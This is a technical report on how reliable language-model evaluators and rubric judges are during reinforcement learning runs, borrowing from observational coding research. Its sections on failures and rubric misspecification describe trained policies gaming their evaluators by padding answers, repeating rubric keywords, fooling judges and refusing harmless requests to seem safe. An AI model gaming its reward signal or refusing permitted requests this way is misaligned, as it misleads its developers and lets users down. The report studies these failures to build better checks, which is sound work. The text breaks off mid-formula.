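# How reliable language model evaluators stay over long reinforcement learning runs

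## Evaluators in reinforcement learning, and what observational research offers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs numerical scores, called rewards, and updating the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, once the models can write fluently. For mathematics and programming, a short program often computes the reward by comparing a final answer with the correct one or running code against tests. No such program exists for medical explanations, essays or advice, so developers commonly use a second language model to score them.

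The model under training is the policy, each response it writes during training is a rollout, and the model that scores rollouts is the evaluator, or judge. Over a long run the evaluator issues millions of scores, and the policy learns the habits those scores favoured. If the evaluator grades differently at the end of the run than at the start, or makes mistakes more often, this affects how the trained model behaves. Researchers who depend on human observers have had a similar worry since at least the 1950s, and they have developed manuals, training routines and statistics to deal with it. Much of this, but not all, applies to language models.

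### The training loop

Many recent runs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, from the reinforcement learning software library verl, describes how it works. The policy first writes several responses to the same prompt, and the evaluator scores each one. The group's average score becomes the baseline, and the update makes responses above the baseline more likely and responses below it less likely. Older algorithms instead train a separate network, the critic, to predict the baseline.

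The number that enters the update is the group-relative advantage. For a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If an evaluator scores four rollouts 7, 5, 5 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training pushes the policy towards the first rollout and away from the last. If the evaluator mistakenly gives the worst rollout a 9 instead, the mean rises to 6.5 and the advantages become +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 and +1.51. Training now reinforces the worst rollout most and pushes the policy away from the two middling ones, even though their scores were correct.

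If all four rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a response has one good paragraph and one bad one, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

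### Reward models, prompted judges and rubric judges

A reward model is trained on many thousands of comparisons in which people, or a stronger model, pick the better of two responses. It learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this requires large volumes of comparisons and that the resulting models tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting.

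A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions to rate a response to a question, for example from 1 to 10. Developers can also fine-tune the model for this task, as Liu and colleagues did. Their judges score each response with a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 gives a reward of 7.4.

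A rubric judge scores responses against a list of criteria, which often differs from prompt to prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and gave each a weight: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In one version, the judge decides separately whether each criterion is met, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. With one criterion of each sort, a response that only covers the essential point and avoids the pitfall earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If the judge also wrongly credits the important point, the reward rises to 0.90. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

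The single rating produced the stronger policies in their experiments. Separate verdicts are easier to audit, though, because each wrong credit can be traced to a particular line of the rubric. The reward alone doesn't show which line was wrong, because a program adds the verdicts up and, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out, quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward.

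An evaluator that gives yes-or-no verdicts has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that it credits, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects. For a rubric judge, these are the shares of unmet criteria that it credits and met criteria that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi combine the two into Youden's index, $J$, which is one minus the sum of the two rates. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Their survey also suggests that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while language models more often err by accepting wrong ones.

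Published error percentages can be shares of all verdicts, which makes them lower than the evaluator's actual error rates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared candidate evaluators with the majority vote of three stronger models. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, they list 75.8% agreement on science prompts, 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmet criteria that the evaluator marks as met, must be higher than 19.8%. If half of the criteria were unmet, the false-positive rate would be 39.6%, the false-negative rate would be 8.8%, and $J$ would be about 0.52. Treating the published percentages as error rates would instead give a $J$ of about 0.76.

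### How many judgments a run needs

Liu and colleagues trained with a global batch size of 1,024 and eight samples per prompt for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. These settings are enough to estimate the total number of rollouts, but only to within a factor of eight, because they do not specify whether the batch size is measured in prompts or rollouts.

Training libraries differ on whether the batch size counts prompts or responses. In the library covered by Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, it counts responses, so dividing it by the number of samples per prompt gives the number of distinct prompts, which would be 128 per step here. In verl, which Liu and colleagues used, it counts prompts, and multiplying it by the number of samples gives the number of responses. Their run therefore very probably produced 8,192 rollouts per step and 9,830,400 in total. At that volume,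 the evaluator has to produce about 23 scores a second for five days. For their slower judges, which reason in writing before they score, Liu and colleagues set aside four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as they used to train the policy.

A rubric multiplies the number of judgments an evaluator makes, because it has the evaluator judge each response on several criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues counted 12,956 criteria across 500 prompts, or about 26 each. Neither group trained at the scale of Liu and colleagues, but their rubrics suggest how many criteria per response a run of that size might involve.

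| Method of scoring | Verdicts per step | Verdicts in 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout, batch counts rollouts | 1,024 | 1.2 million |
| One score per rollout, batch counts prompts | 8,192 | 9.8 million |
| 7.44 criteria per prompt, batch counts prompts | about 61,000 | about 73 million |
| 26 criteria per prompt, batch counts prompts | about 212,000 | about 255 million |

An evaluator can return several verdicts in one call. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) both put the entire rubric into one call per response. The first version of Gunjal and colleagues' method judges each criterion in its own call, so the number of calls grows with the rubric. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reduces the number of criteria to judge by selecting among them. Its method used half the criteria and came within 0.1 points of standard training on the full rubric. Comparing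 responses in pairs can require many more judgements, since a group of eight contains 28 distinct pairs. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took roughly six times as long as scoring each response alone.

At these volumes, even a good evaluator makes many mistakes. A 1% error rate would produce about 98,000 wrong rewards in Liu and colleagues' run, too many for any team of people to review. Auditors therefore have to work from samples, as observational researchers do.

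### What human observers do

In observational coding, trained people follow a written manual to assign each piece of behaviour or text to a category. The manual should have a category for everything that can occur. *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings* gives the example of someone saying "yeah, I agree!" in a team meeting about parking. Even if the study is only about problems and solutions, the coder has to assign that remark to a category. The manual should also state what each category excludes. *Methodological considerations for observational coding of eating and feeding behaviors in children* advises stating, for instance, that a sip of water does not count as a bite of food.

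Coders then have to qualify. In a classroom study of autistic children, *Using Heart Rate and Behaviors to Predict Effective Intervention Strategies for Children*, coders needed a reliability score of at least 80% on three consecutive videos before they could code in class. They needed the same minimum score on two live observations before they could code alone.

Observational research involves far fewer judgments than reinforcement learning. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) work through an example in which five observers read 40 newspaper articles and rate how each one portrays a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Some observers skipped some articles, which left 159 judgments. A single training step in Liu and colleagues' run needs about fifty times as many.

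What carries over is the reasoning about when to trust such data. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three tests.

Stability is the degree to which a coder, given the same material again later, codes it the same way. An evaluator's stability can be tested by sending the same response through the same model with the same instructions a second time. The two judgments may differ even when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran their judges at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words.

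Reproducibility, which Krippendorff here calls replicability, is the degree to which different coders working independently from the same instructions reach the same result. It is the stronger test because it captures both each coder's own inconsistency and differences in how coders read the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar test by sending an identical grading message to their training evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and to three frontier models from different developers. The training evaluator matched the majority of the three on about 92% of criteria. This figure is raw agreement and, unlike an agreement coefficient, does not correct for chance.

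Accuracy compares the codes with a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks it as the strongest evidence and the hardest to get, because standards are rarely available and anyone who had one for all the material wouldn't need coders. A standard for a small sample is realistic. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of three frontier models against human graders in medicine and science and got macro-F1 scores (an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally) of 79.4 to 81.3. They say these scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. They treat the panel as a better reference than the training evaluator, but do not call it ground truth.

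Krippendorff treats all three tests as tests of reliability, but many measurement specialists use the word only for consistency. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. The narrower sense is more useful for training runs because it separates consistency from accuracy, which need different checks.

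Validity also matters, meaning whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. An evaluator can apply a rubric faithfully and still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original, untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. Better agreement between evaluators would not have exposed this problem.

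### Random error, constant bias and two kinds of drift

A simple equation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to sort out what can go wrong. It treats the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is random error unrelated to anything in the response. For example, the same response can score 6 once and 7 the next time. Noise makes comparisons within a group less reliable, but over many groups it does not favour any particular kind of response.

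Bias is error that tends in one direction, and its effect depends on whether it is the same for every rollout. An evaluator that adds one point to everything turns scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 into 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean also rises by one, so the advantages don't change. *Rubric Dropout* applies the same logic to monitoring. It plots the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores over a run. A fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it cannot make the gap between the curves widen during the run.

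That argument holds only if the offset is the same for every response. Suppose an evaluator adds a point to any answer over 500 words. Some rollouts in a group get the point and others don't, so the policy can learn to write longer answers. If 10% of answers are that long at the start of the run and 80% at the end, the average bias grows from 0.1 to 0.8 points even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

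When people say that an evaluator has drifted, they may mean that a fixed evaluator errs more or less often because the policy now writes different responses. This report calls that response shift, and it is one of two things they may mean. Gupta and Joshi cite the case of a verifier that worked without reference answers. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

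The other kind is evaluator change, in which the same response would now get a different score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies this in commercial products where a language model scores a stream of live outputs. If the company uses that model through a provider's API, a new version or an edited scoring prompt can alter the scores without any announcement. When the average score then changes, the team cannot tell whether the product or the evaluator changed.

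Average reward is just as ambiguous during training. It may rise because the policy has improved, because the evaluator has become more lenient, or because the policy has found something that the evaluator overrates. Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed set of items with fixed human labels that the current judge repeatedly re-scores. Changes in the product can't alter these items, so apart from random variation, only a change in the judge can move their scores. But anchors are less useful in a training run because they also don't reflect changes in the policy's outputs. In the 500-word example, every anchor would keep its old score to the end, and an auditor who looked only at the anchors would find nothing wrong.

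### Where the comparison with people holds, and where it fails

The comparison holds best for instructions. Human coders and language models both work from written instructions that someone else may read differently, and a second, independent reader is a good way to find the ambiguous parts. The comparison also holds for sampling. Hayes and Krippendorff want reliability data to come from something close to a random sample of the material, and a test set collected before training no longer meets that condition once the policy's writing changes.

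Unlike human observers, a model with fixed weights does not tire, remember earlier items or slide into habits. It scores the nine-millionth rollout with the same weights as the first. Its stability is also easier to test than a person's, because re-scoring takes little effort and the first score cannot influence the second as long as each call starts afresh.

But the weights are only part of the evaluator. The scoring prompt, the sampling settings, the model version behind a provider's interface and the code that extracts a score from the judge's text can all change during a run. Score extraction can fail often. Before a final round of training, the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues produced badly formatted output, such as text that never stopped, 5 to 10% of the time. In those cases, the reward depends on the pipeline's rule for unreadable verdicts.

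Language model evaluators are also less independent of one another than human raters, who bring different histories to the same newspaper articles. The models have overlapping training data and overlapping blind spots, and Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine frontier judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. High agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people. In most runs, a single evaluator assigns all the rewards, so its quirks never average out against another evaluator's.

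The biggest difference is that a policy adapts to its evaluator. It gets something like millions of attempts to find out what the evaluator rewards, with an update after every batch that favours whatever scored well. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained ended up writing responses that fooled both the training judge and a much larger one. People may behave differently when they know that someone is watching, but a child in a feeding study does not get millions of attempts to find out which movements the coder counts as bites. The coding manuals and reliability statistics of observational research come from a setting where the material does not adapt to the coder.

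## Writing the rubric as a coding manual

Loose wording in a rubric can do more damage in a training run than in a classroom study, because the policy adapts to whatever its evaluator credits. People who write coding manuals have long practice at tightening such wording. *Draft a Coding Manual*, a guide from the video-coding program Datavyu, recommends writing for a reader who doesn't know the rules, since new coders won't know them and the author will have forgotten them in a few years. For example, "object touch" becomes contact of at least one finger, for at least half a second, with a detached object that the child could hold. A language model evaluator is always in the position of a new coder, because each call starts with only the prompt.

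### What a manual contains

*Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual*, by Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, describes a protocol for observing students in class, often while they use educational software. Observers record separate codes for each student's behaviour and emotional state.

The manual defines the unit that receives one code. Observers have up to 20 seconds per student but record only the first behaviour and the first emotional state they see. They observe students in a fixed order, which according to the University of Pennsylvania avoids a bias towards the more interesting activities in the room. A rubric similarly needs to define which text counts, because the evaluator may see the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, and a response may recommend one dose in its second paragraph and another in its last. BROMP's first-seen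 rule would work badly for a medical answer, since the patient reads all of it. A safer rule is to fail a response on any criterion where it contradicts itself.

Each code's definition also states what the code excludes. For example, a student is coded as bored if they find the activity dull or tedious, but not just for being off task. Rubrics often lack this kind of detail. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of awarding 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed". It suggests defining such words with a checklist, a measurable threshold, examples of what does and doesn't qualify, or a decision rule. One such rule would count an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example.

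The manual also lists borderline cases and how to code them. For example, a student who has stopped working and is waiting with a raised hand is probably on task, unless the student seems to be manipulating the teacher to avoid work. The equivalent in a rubric is a short list of borderline cases, each marked as meeting or failing the criterion.

Finally, the codes are mutually exclusive and cover every case. BROMP's most common behaviour scheme has five codes: on task, on-task conversation, off task, gaming the system, and "?" for anything else. In a rubric, a criterion can't be both met and unmet, but two criteria can still overlap. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark paper on Saudi dialect and culture, requires that no two criteria overlap and that together they cover the whole correct answer. Overlapping criteria reward the policy twice for the same fact, and a gap leaves part of the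 answer unrewarded.

Gaps in rubrics seem to be very common. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had language models look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. By majority vote, five models judged that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. But the models agreed poorly about which criteria had flaws, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the flaw (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more when grading responses against the same criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, so a model's audit of a rubric deserves less trust than its grading.

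BROMP researchers usually drop classroom observations coded "?" when they build software from the data, but a training run needs a reward for every rollout. Suppose a response meets two of four equally weighted criteria, fails one, and is too garbled for a verdict on the last. If the program counts the missing verdict as a failure, the reward is 0.50. If it drops that criterion from the total, the reward is 0.67, so garbled text can raise the reward. Counting the missing verdict as a failure is usually safer when the response is at fault, but if the evaluator's own output is at fault, the program should query the evaluator again.

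### Yes-or-no criteria and point scales

Large rubrics mostly use yes-or-no criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) counts 48,562 of them in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It also cites Mallinar and colleagues, who significantly improved agreement between raters by breaking rating scales into yes-or-no items.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, compares yes-or-no grading with grading that adds a middle level for partial credit. Language model judges matched human graders with macro-F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with the middle level. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit introduces ambiguity without improving discrimination. But the drop of around 0.2 doesn't by itself show that partial credit confuses judges, because matching on three levels is harder than matching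 on two. If all levels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three.

The way judges use fine scales is better evidence against them. In *Autorubric*, Gemini-3-Flash chose exactly the right level on 38 to 58% of items, depending on the criterion, and came within one level on 85 to 93%. It tended to avoid the middle of the scale. Even so, *Autorubric* says its data don't support yes-or-no criteria as a universal default, because the criteria with scales also covered different things from the yes-or-no ones.

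Where a scale is necessary, about five levels seems to be enough. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that reliability improved modestly when a scale went from three points to five, but not consistently when it went to seven. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Their reliability on that scale varied greatly with the task. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect, it was 0.97 for judging whether sentences have similar meanings and 0.57 for judging summaries, compared with 0.98 and 0.93 for people.

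For training, yes-or-no criteria are better suited to anything a grader can check against the text, with a short scale for qualities such as tone. A rubric of 20 yes-or-no items still gives a finely graded total, so a whole group of rollouts rarely ties.

### Single and compound criteria

A compound criterion puts several requirements into one item. Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect of this by splitting such criteria into equally weighted parts and having the same model regrade the same responses. The table shows the arithmetic for a criterion worth 6 points that lists three facts.

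| Facts in the response | "At least one of" | "All of" | Split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The scores moved as expected from the arithmetic. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering and grading models, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9. If the grader had just become stricter or more lenient, both would have moved in the same direction. The effect reverses for criteria that deduct points, and splitting mostly raised scores on a mental health benchmark with many of these criteria.

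The ranking of the six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared stayed the same, which is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, which depends on the differences between responses to the same prompt. An "at least one of" criterion gives the same score to a rollout with one fact and a rollout with three, so the policy gets no extra reward for adding the other two. Under an "all of" criterion, a rollout with two of the three facts scores no higher than a rollout with none.

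Splitting is sometimes the wrong choice. If the three facts are interchangeable, such as three helplines when the patient needs only one, splitting rewards the policy for listing them all. If a partial answer is dangerous, such as a dose without its daily maximum, the physician may have intended to give credit only when all the facts are present.

A rubric also shouldn't reduce every quality to a list of small signs. Ocumpaugh and colleagues report that agreement between observers falls substantially when they focus on specific cues instead of judging behaviour as a whole. For instance, frustrated students often smile, so a criterion based on smiling would identify the wrong students. The same probably applies to a reassuring tone in a medical answer.

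### How many criteria to judge per call

The usual reason for judging each criterion in its own call is to avoid the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of a response influences its verdicts on individual criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve language models for this effect on essay scoring. After a statistical adjustment, each model's scores for different traits still correlated, by 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. The paper found no credible evidence that this effect is larger than in trained people using the same scoring scheme, and it treats the question as unresolved.

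Grading each criterion in a separate call has made little difference where researchers have also tried grading all the criteria at once. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two methods on a medical sample, agreement with human experts differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models both ways on 5,003 response-criterion pairs. The choice of method changed individual figures but not their conclusions about how the judges compared.

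Separate calls also cost more, though the cost grows more slowly than the number of requests. One call for the whole rubric is a reasonable default, as long as someone first grades a sample both ways. The sample should include the longest rubrics, because *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) lists the number of criteria as one factor that makes a grading prompt demanding.

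### Three ways evaluators give undeserved credit

From four training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training evaluator credited a criterion and all three members of the reference panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the evaluator had failed, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. One criterion in their rubrics requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The last column shows how each type of failure could occur with this criterion.

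| Failure | Share | Most common form | Example of a response wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | One of two required points is missing (32.9%) | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Implicit content treated as stated | 34.6% | The evaluator infers a claim that the response never makes (17.9%) | "Mild anaemia on a blood test is often normal in pregnancy." |
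| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The response is only on the right topic (21.1%) | "Pregnancy changes the blood in many ways." |

The weaker evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, and its wrong credits became more frequent as training went on. The mix of error types was nearly the same for both evaluators, in both medicine and science, and throughout training. Someone writing a rubric can therefore prepare for these errors without knowing which model will apply it. Language models both graded the answers and sorted the errors into types, so the exact shares are less certain than the broad pattern.

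The grading prompt already required the evaluator to mark a criterion unmet if the response missed any part of it. The evaluator broke this rule in more than a third of the cases where it wrongly gave credit. The prompt also made an exception for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item was enough. If a rubric author writes "including fever, rash and joint pain" and means all three, a response that mentions only one still meets the criterion under this prompt.

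### Rewriting a medical criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues quote a HealthBench criterion about venous dermatitis, a skin condition of the lower legs caused by poor circulation in the veins: "Advises reasons for seeking healthcare advice, such as the risk of venous ulceration." Suppose a response says, "See your doctor about this rash, because it can lead to complications." One grader could accept "complications" as a reason, and another could reject it as too vague, because the criterion leaves open how specific a reason must be.

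The first step is to decide what the reader needs to learn. If a physician decides that it is the risk of ulcers in particular, the criterion can't use "such as", because that would let any other reason count. The revised criterion is "Advises seeing a health professional and explains that venous dermatitis can lead to leg ulcers."

That criterion is compound, so the next step is to split it into one criterion for the advice to see a health professional and another for the statement about ulcers. The sample response meets only the first, and good advice can no longer make up for a missing explanation in the evaluator's score.

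The ulcer criterion needs a rule that the response must state the claim explicitly, so that the evaluator doesn't infer it. *Beyond Fluency* records for every criterion whether a response must state the content or may imply it.

Imprecise matching calls for a list of what counts as the same claim and what doesn't, followed by an example of each. The finished criterion reads:

> The response must state explicitly that venous dermatitis can lead to leg ulcers. Advice to see a doctor is not enough. "Venous ulcer", "leg ulcer" and "open sore on the lower leg" all count, but "complications", "infection" and "skin damage" do not. The response must present ulcers as a possible result of the condition, not just mention them. Met: "Without treatment, this can turn into an open sore near your ankle." Not met: "Get it checked, because it can become serious."

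In theory, this rules out the three failures, but the evaluator may not follow the rubric, as the broken rule on partial credit shows. Before training starts, the author should therefore write a near miss for each type of failure and check that the evaluator rejects them all.

A precise criterion can leave out good advice. A response that warns about infection now gets no credit for it, although infection is also a good reason to see a doctor. If the warning deserves credit, it needs its own criterion. Over-strict criteria may already be common. In Dixit and Hosseini's audit, the majority of models flagged 55.9% of the physicians' criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing.

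The physician's decision in the first step is also hard to automate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model working without human labels split rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and clarified wording that a panel of five judges disagreed on. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people, which can happen when clearer wording leads every judge to the same wrong reading.

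### When the rubric itself is wrong

A rubric that leaves out something important produces misleading grades even when judges apply it perfectly. Regrading with the same rubric cannot reveal this problem, called rubric misspecification, so Mahmoud and colleagues also had their reference panel compare responses without the rubric.

In the medical run with the better evaluator, the panel with the rubric and the panel without it both picked a clear winner on 432 of 500 prompts. On 304 of these, only the judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

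| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. If the policy adds a paragraph with one required fact and two false claims, it gains the points for the fact and often loses nothing for the false claims. Over the run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

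When they repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding faults, the panels conflicted in this way on 33.0% of prompts with a clear winner, compared with 70.4% in the original comparison. That fits the explanation, but the two sets of prompts and rubrics also differ in other ways. Nobody has yet repeated the training with only the rubric's balance changed.

Even the judges without the rubric had a prompt that listed conciseness as a quality to rate and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they directly penalize the kind of answer the training had produced. The experiment shows that scores under the rubric and under a reasonable general standard diverge, but not how many patients or doctors would prefer the untrained model's answers.

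A better evaluator reduces the drop in overall rating but doesn't eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B did. Eliminating the remaining drop requires changing the rubric.

BROMP's developers were studying why students were learning less from a piece of software than expected, and in the classroom they saw many students exploiting the program to advance without learning the material. These students were neither on task nor off task in the usual sense, so the developers gave the behaviour its own code, "gaming the system". Rubric writers can likewise add penalties for the ways a policy is likely to game the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the examples of padding an answer to seem complete, refusing harmless requests to seem safe, and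 repeating the rubric's keywords, for example by announcing that safety has been ensured.

Scoring penalties separately from credits lets an auditor tell a correct answer that lost points for padding from a wrong answer that collected partial credit, even when both have the same total. But no list of penalties will be complete, because an answer can go wrong in many more ways than there are facts it should contain. Comparisons without the rubric are therefore worth repeating during a run, however careful the rubric is.

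### Versions and a log of rulings

Manuals change as coders encounter unexpected cases. Datavyu recommends recording who made each change and when. BROMP's developers ask researchers to describe how any new category differs from existing ones, and to report their decisions about common ambiguous cases. They advise against changing the scheme during fieldwork that measures how common a behaviour is, because the change may distort the estimates. Editing a rubric mid-run raises a similar problem.

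Each stored verdict from an AI evaluator should include the versions of the rubric, the grading prompt, the evaluator model and the code that parses its output. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the policy meets a criterion more often because it improved or because someone reworded the criterion.

The log of rulings records the cases that led to the rewording. For a response that says venous dermatitis can make the skin "break down", the entry would give the criterion, the passage, the decision, the reason, the date and the name of the physician who decided. Human coders can discuss such a case in a meeting and remember it the next day, but a language model can't, so the ruling has no effect until someone adds it to the prompt, which creates a new version. The author should then rerun the near misses, since a sentence that fixes one case can change the verdict on another.

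No team could do this for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set has 12,519 prompts with about 26 criteria each, or roughly 325,000 criteria in total. Most rulings therefore have to be general, such as whether implied content counts and what "including" means, and they belong in the grading prompt that all criteria share. Individual rulings are worth the effort for criteria that carry a lot of weight, recur across many prompts, or keep producing disagreement between the training evaluator and the reference panel.

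## Choosing and computing a reliability coefficient

A reliability coefficient measures how closely repeated scores of the same responses agree. An auditor can use one to find out whether rewording a criterion has made an evaluator more consistent, or how far two evaluators differ. Different coefficients can give very different values on the same data. Most were not designed for the conditions of a training run, where the share of good responses changes as the policy learns and only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the update.

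### Coefficients for verdicts

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 responses against one criterion, then judges them all again. It passes 52 both times, fails 32 both times and changes its verdict on 16, eight in each direction. Percent agreement, $p_o$, is 84%. Some of that is luck. Each pass credited 60 responses, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same pass rate would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, $p_e$:

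$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here it is 0.32/0.48, or 0.67.

Kappa suits two sets of verdicts in unordered categories. On a scale from 0 to 9, it treats a disagreement between 6 and 7 the same as one between 0 and 9. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by their distance. If the distances are squared, the disagreement between 0 and 9 gets 81 times the weight of the one between 6 and 7.

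Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It works for any number of evaluators or passes and for any type of scale, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as the only one of the common agreement coefficients that can handle missing scores. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same response and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data. For numerical scores, the disagreement is the squared difference. If an evaluator scores four rollouts 7, 5, 5 and 3, and then 6, 5, 6 and 3, the squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so $D_o$ is 0.5. Any two of the eight scores differ by 4 on average when squared, so alpha is 0.875.

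Alpha's tolerance of gaps can hide a problem. If the evaluator's output is unreadable mostly on difficult responses, alpha describes only the easier ones.

### Coefficients for numerical scores

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. Its two main versions differ in what they count as error:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pass}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

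The extra term, $\sigma^2_{\text{pass}}$, is the variance from differences in overall strictness between passes. If a second pass adds a point to each of the scores 7, 5, 5 and 3, the consistency version is 1 and the agreement version is 0.84. Such a shift doesn't affect the advantages, so the consistency version is right for judging the training signal. Comparing average rewards from different steps requires the agreement version, because the shift changes those averages.

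Reporting only "ICC" is ambiguous because the coefficient has several forms. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) gives guidelines for choosing among six. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) count ten and ask researchers to name the one they used.

The variances come from mean squares. For $n$ responses scored in $k$ passes, $MS_{\text{response}}$ is $k$ times the variance of the responses' average scores. $MS_{\text{error}}$ is the sum of squares left after removing each response's and each pass's average, divided by $(n-1)(k-1)$. Then

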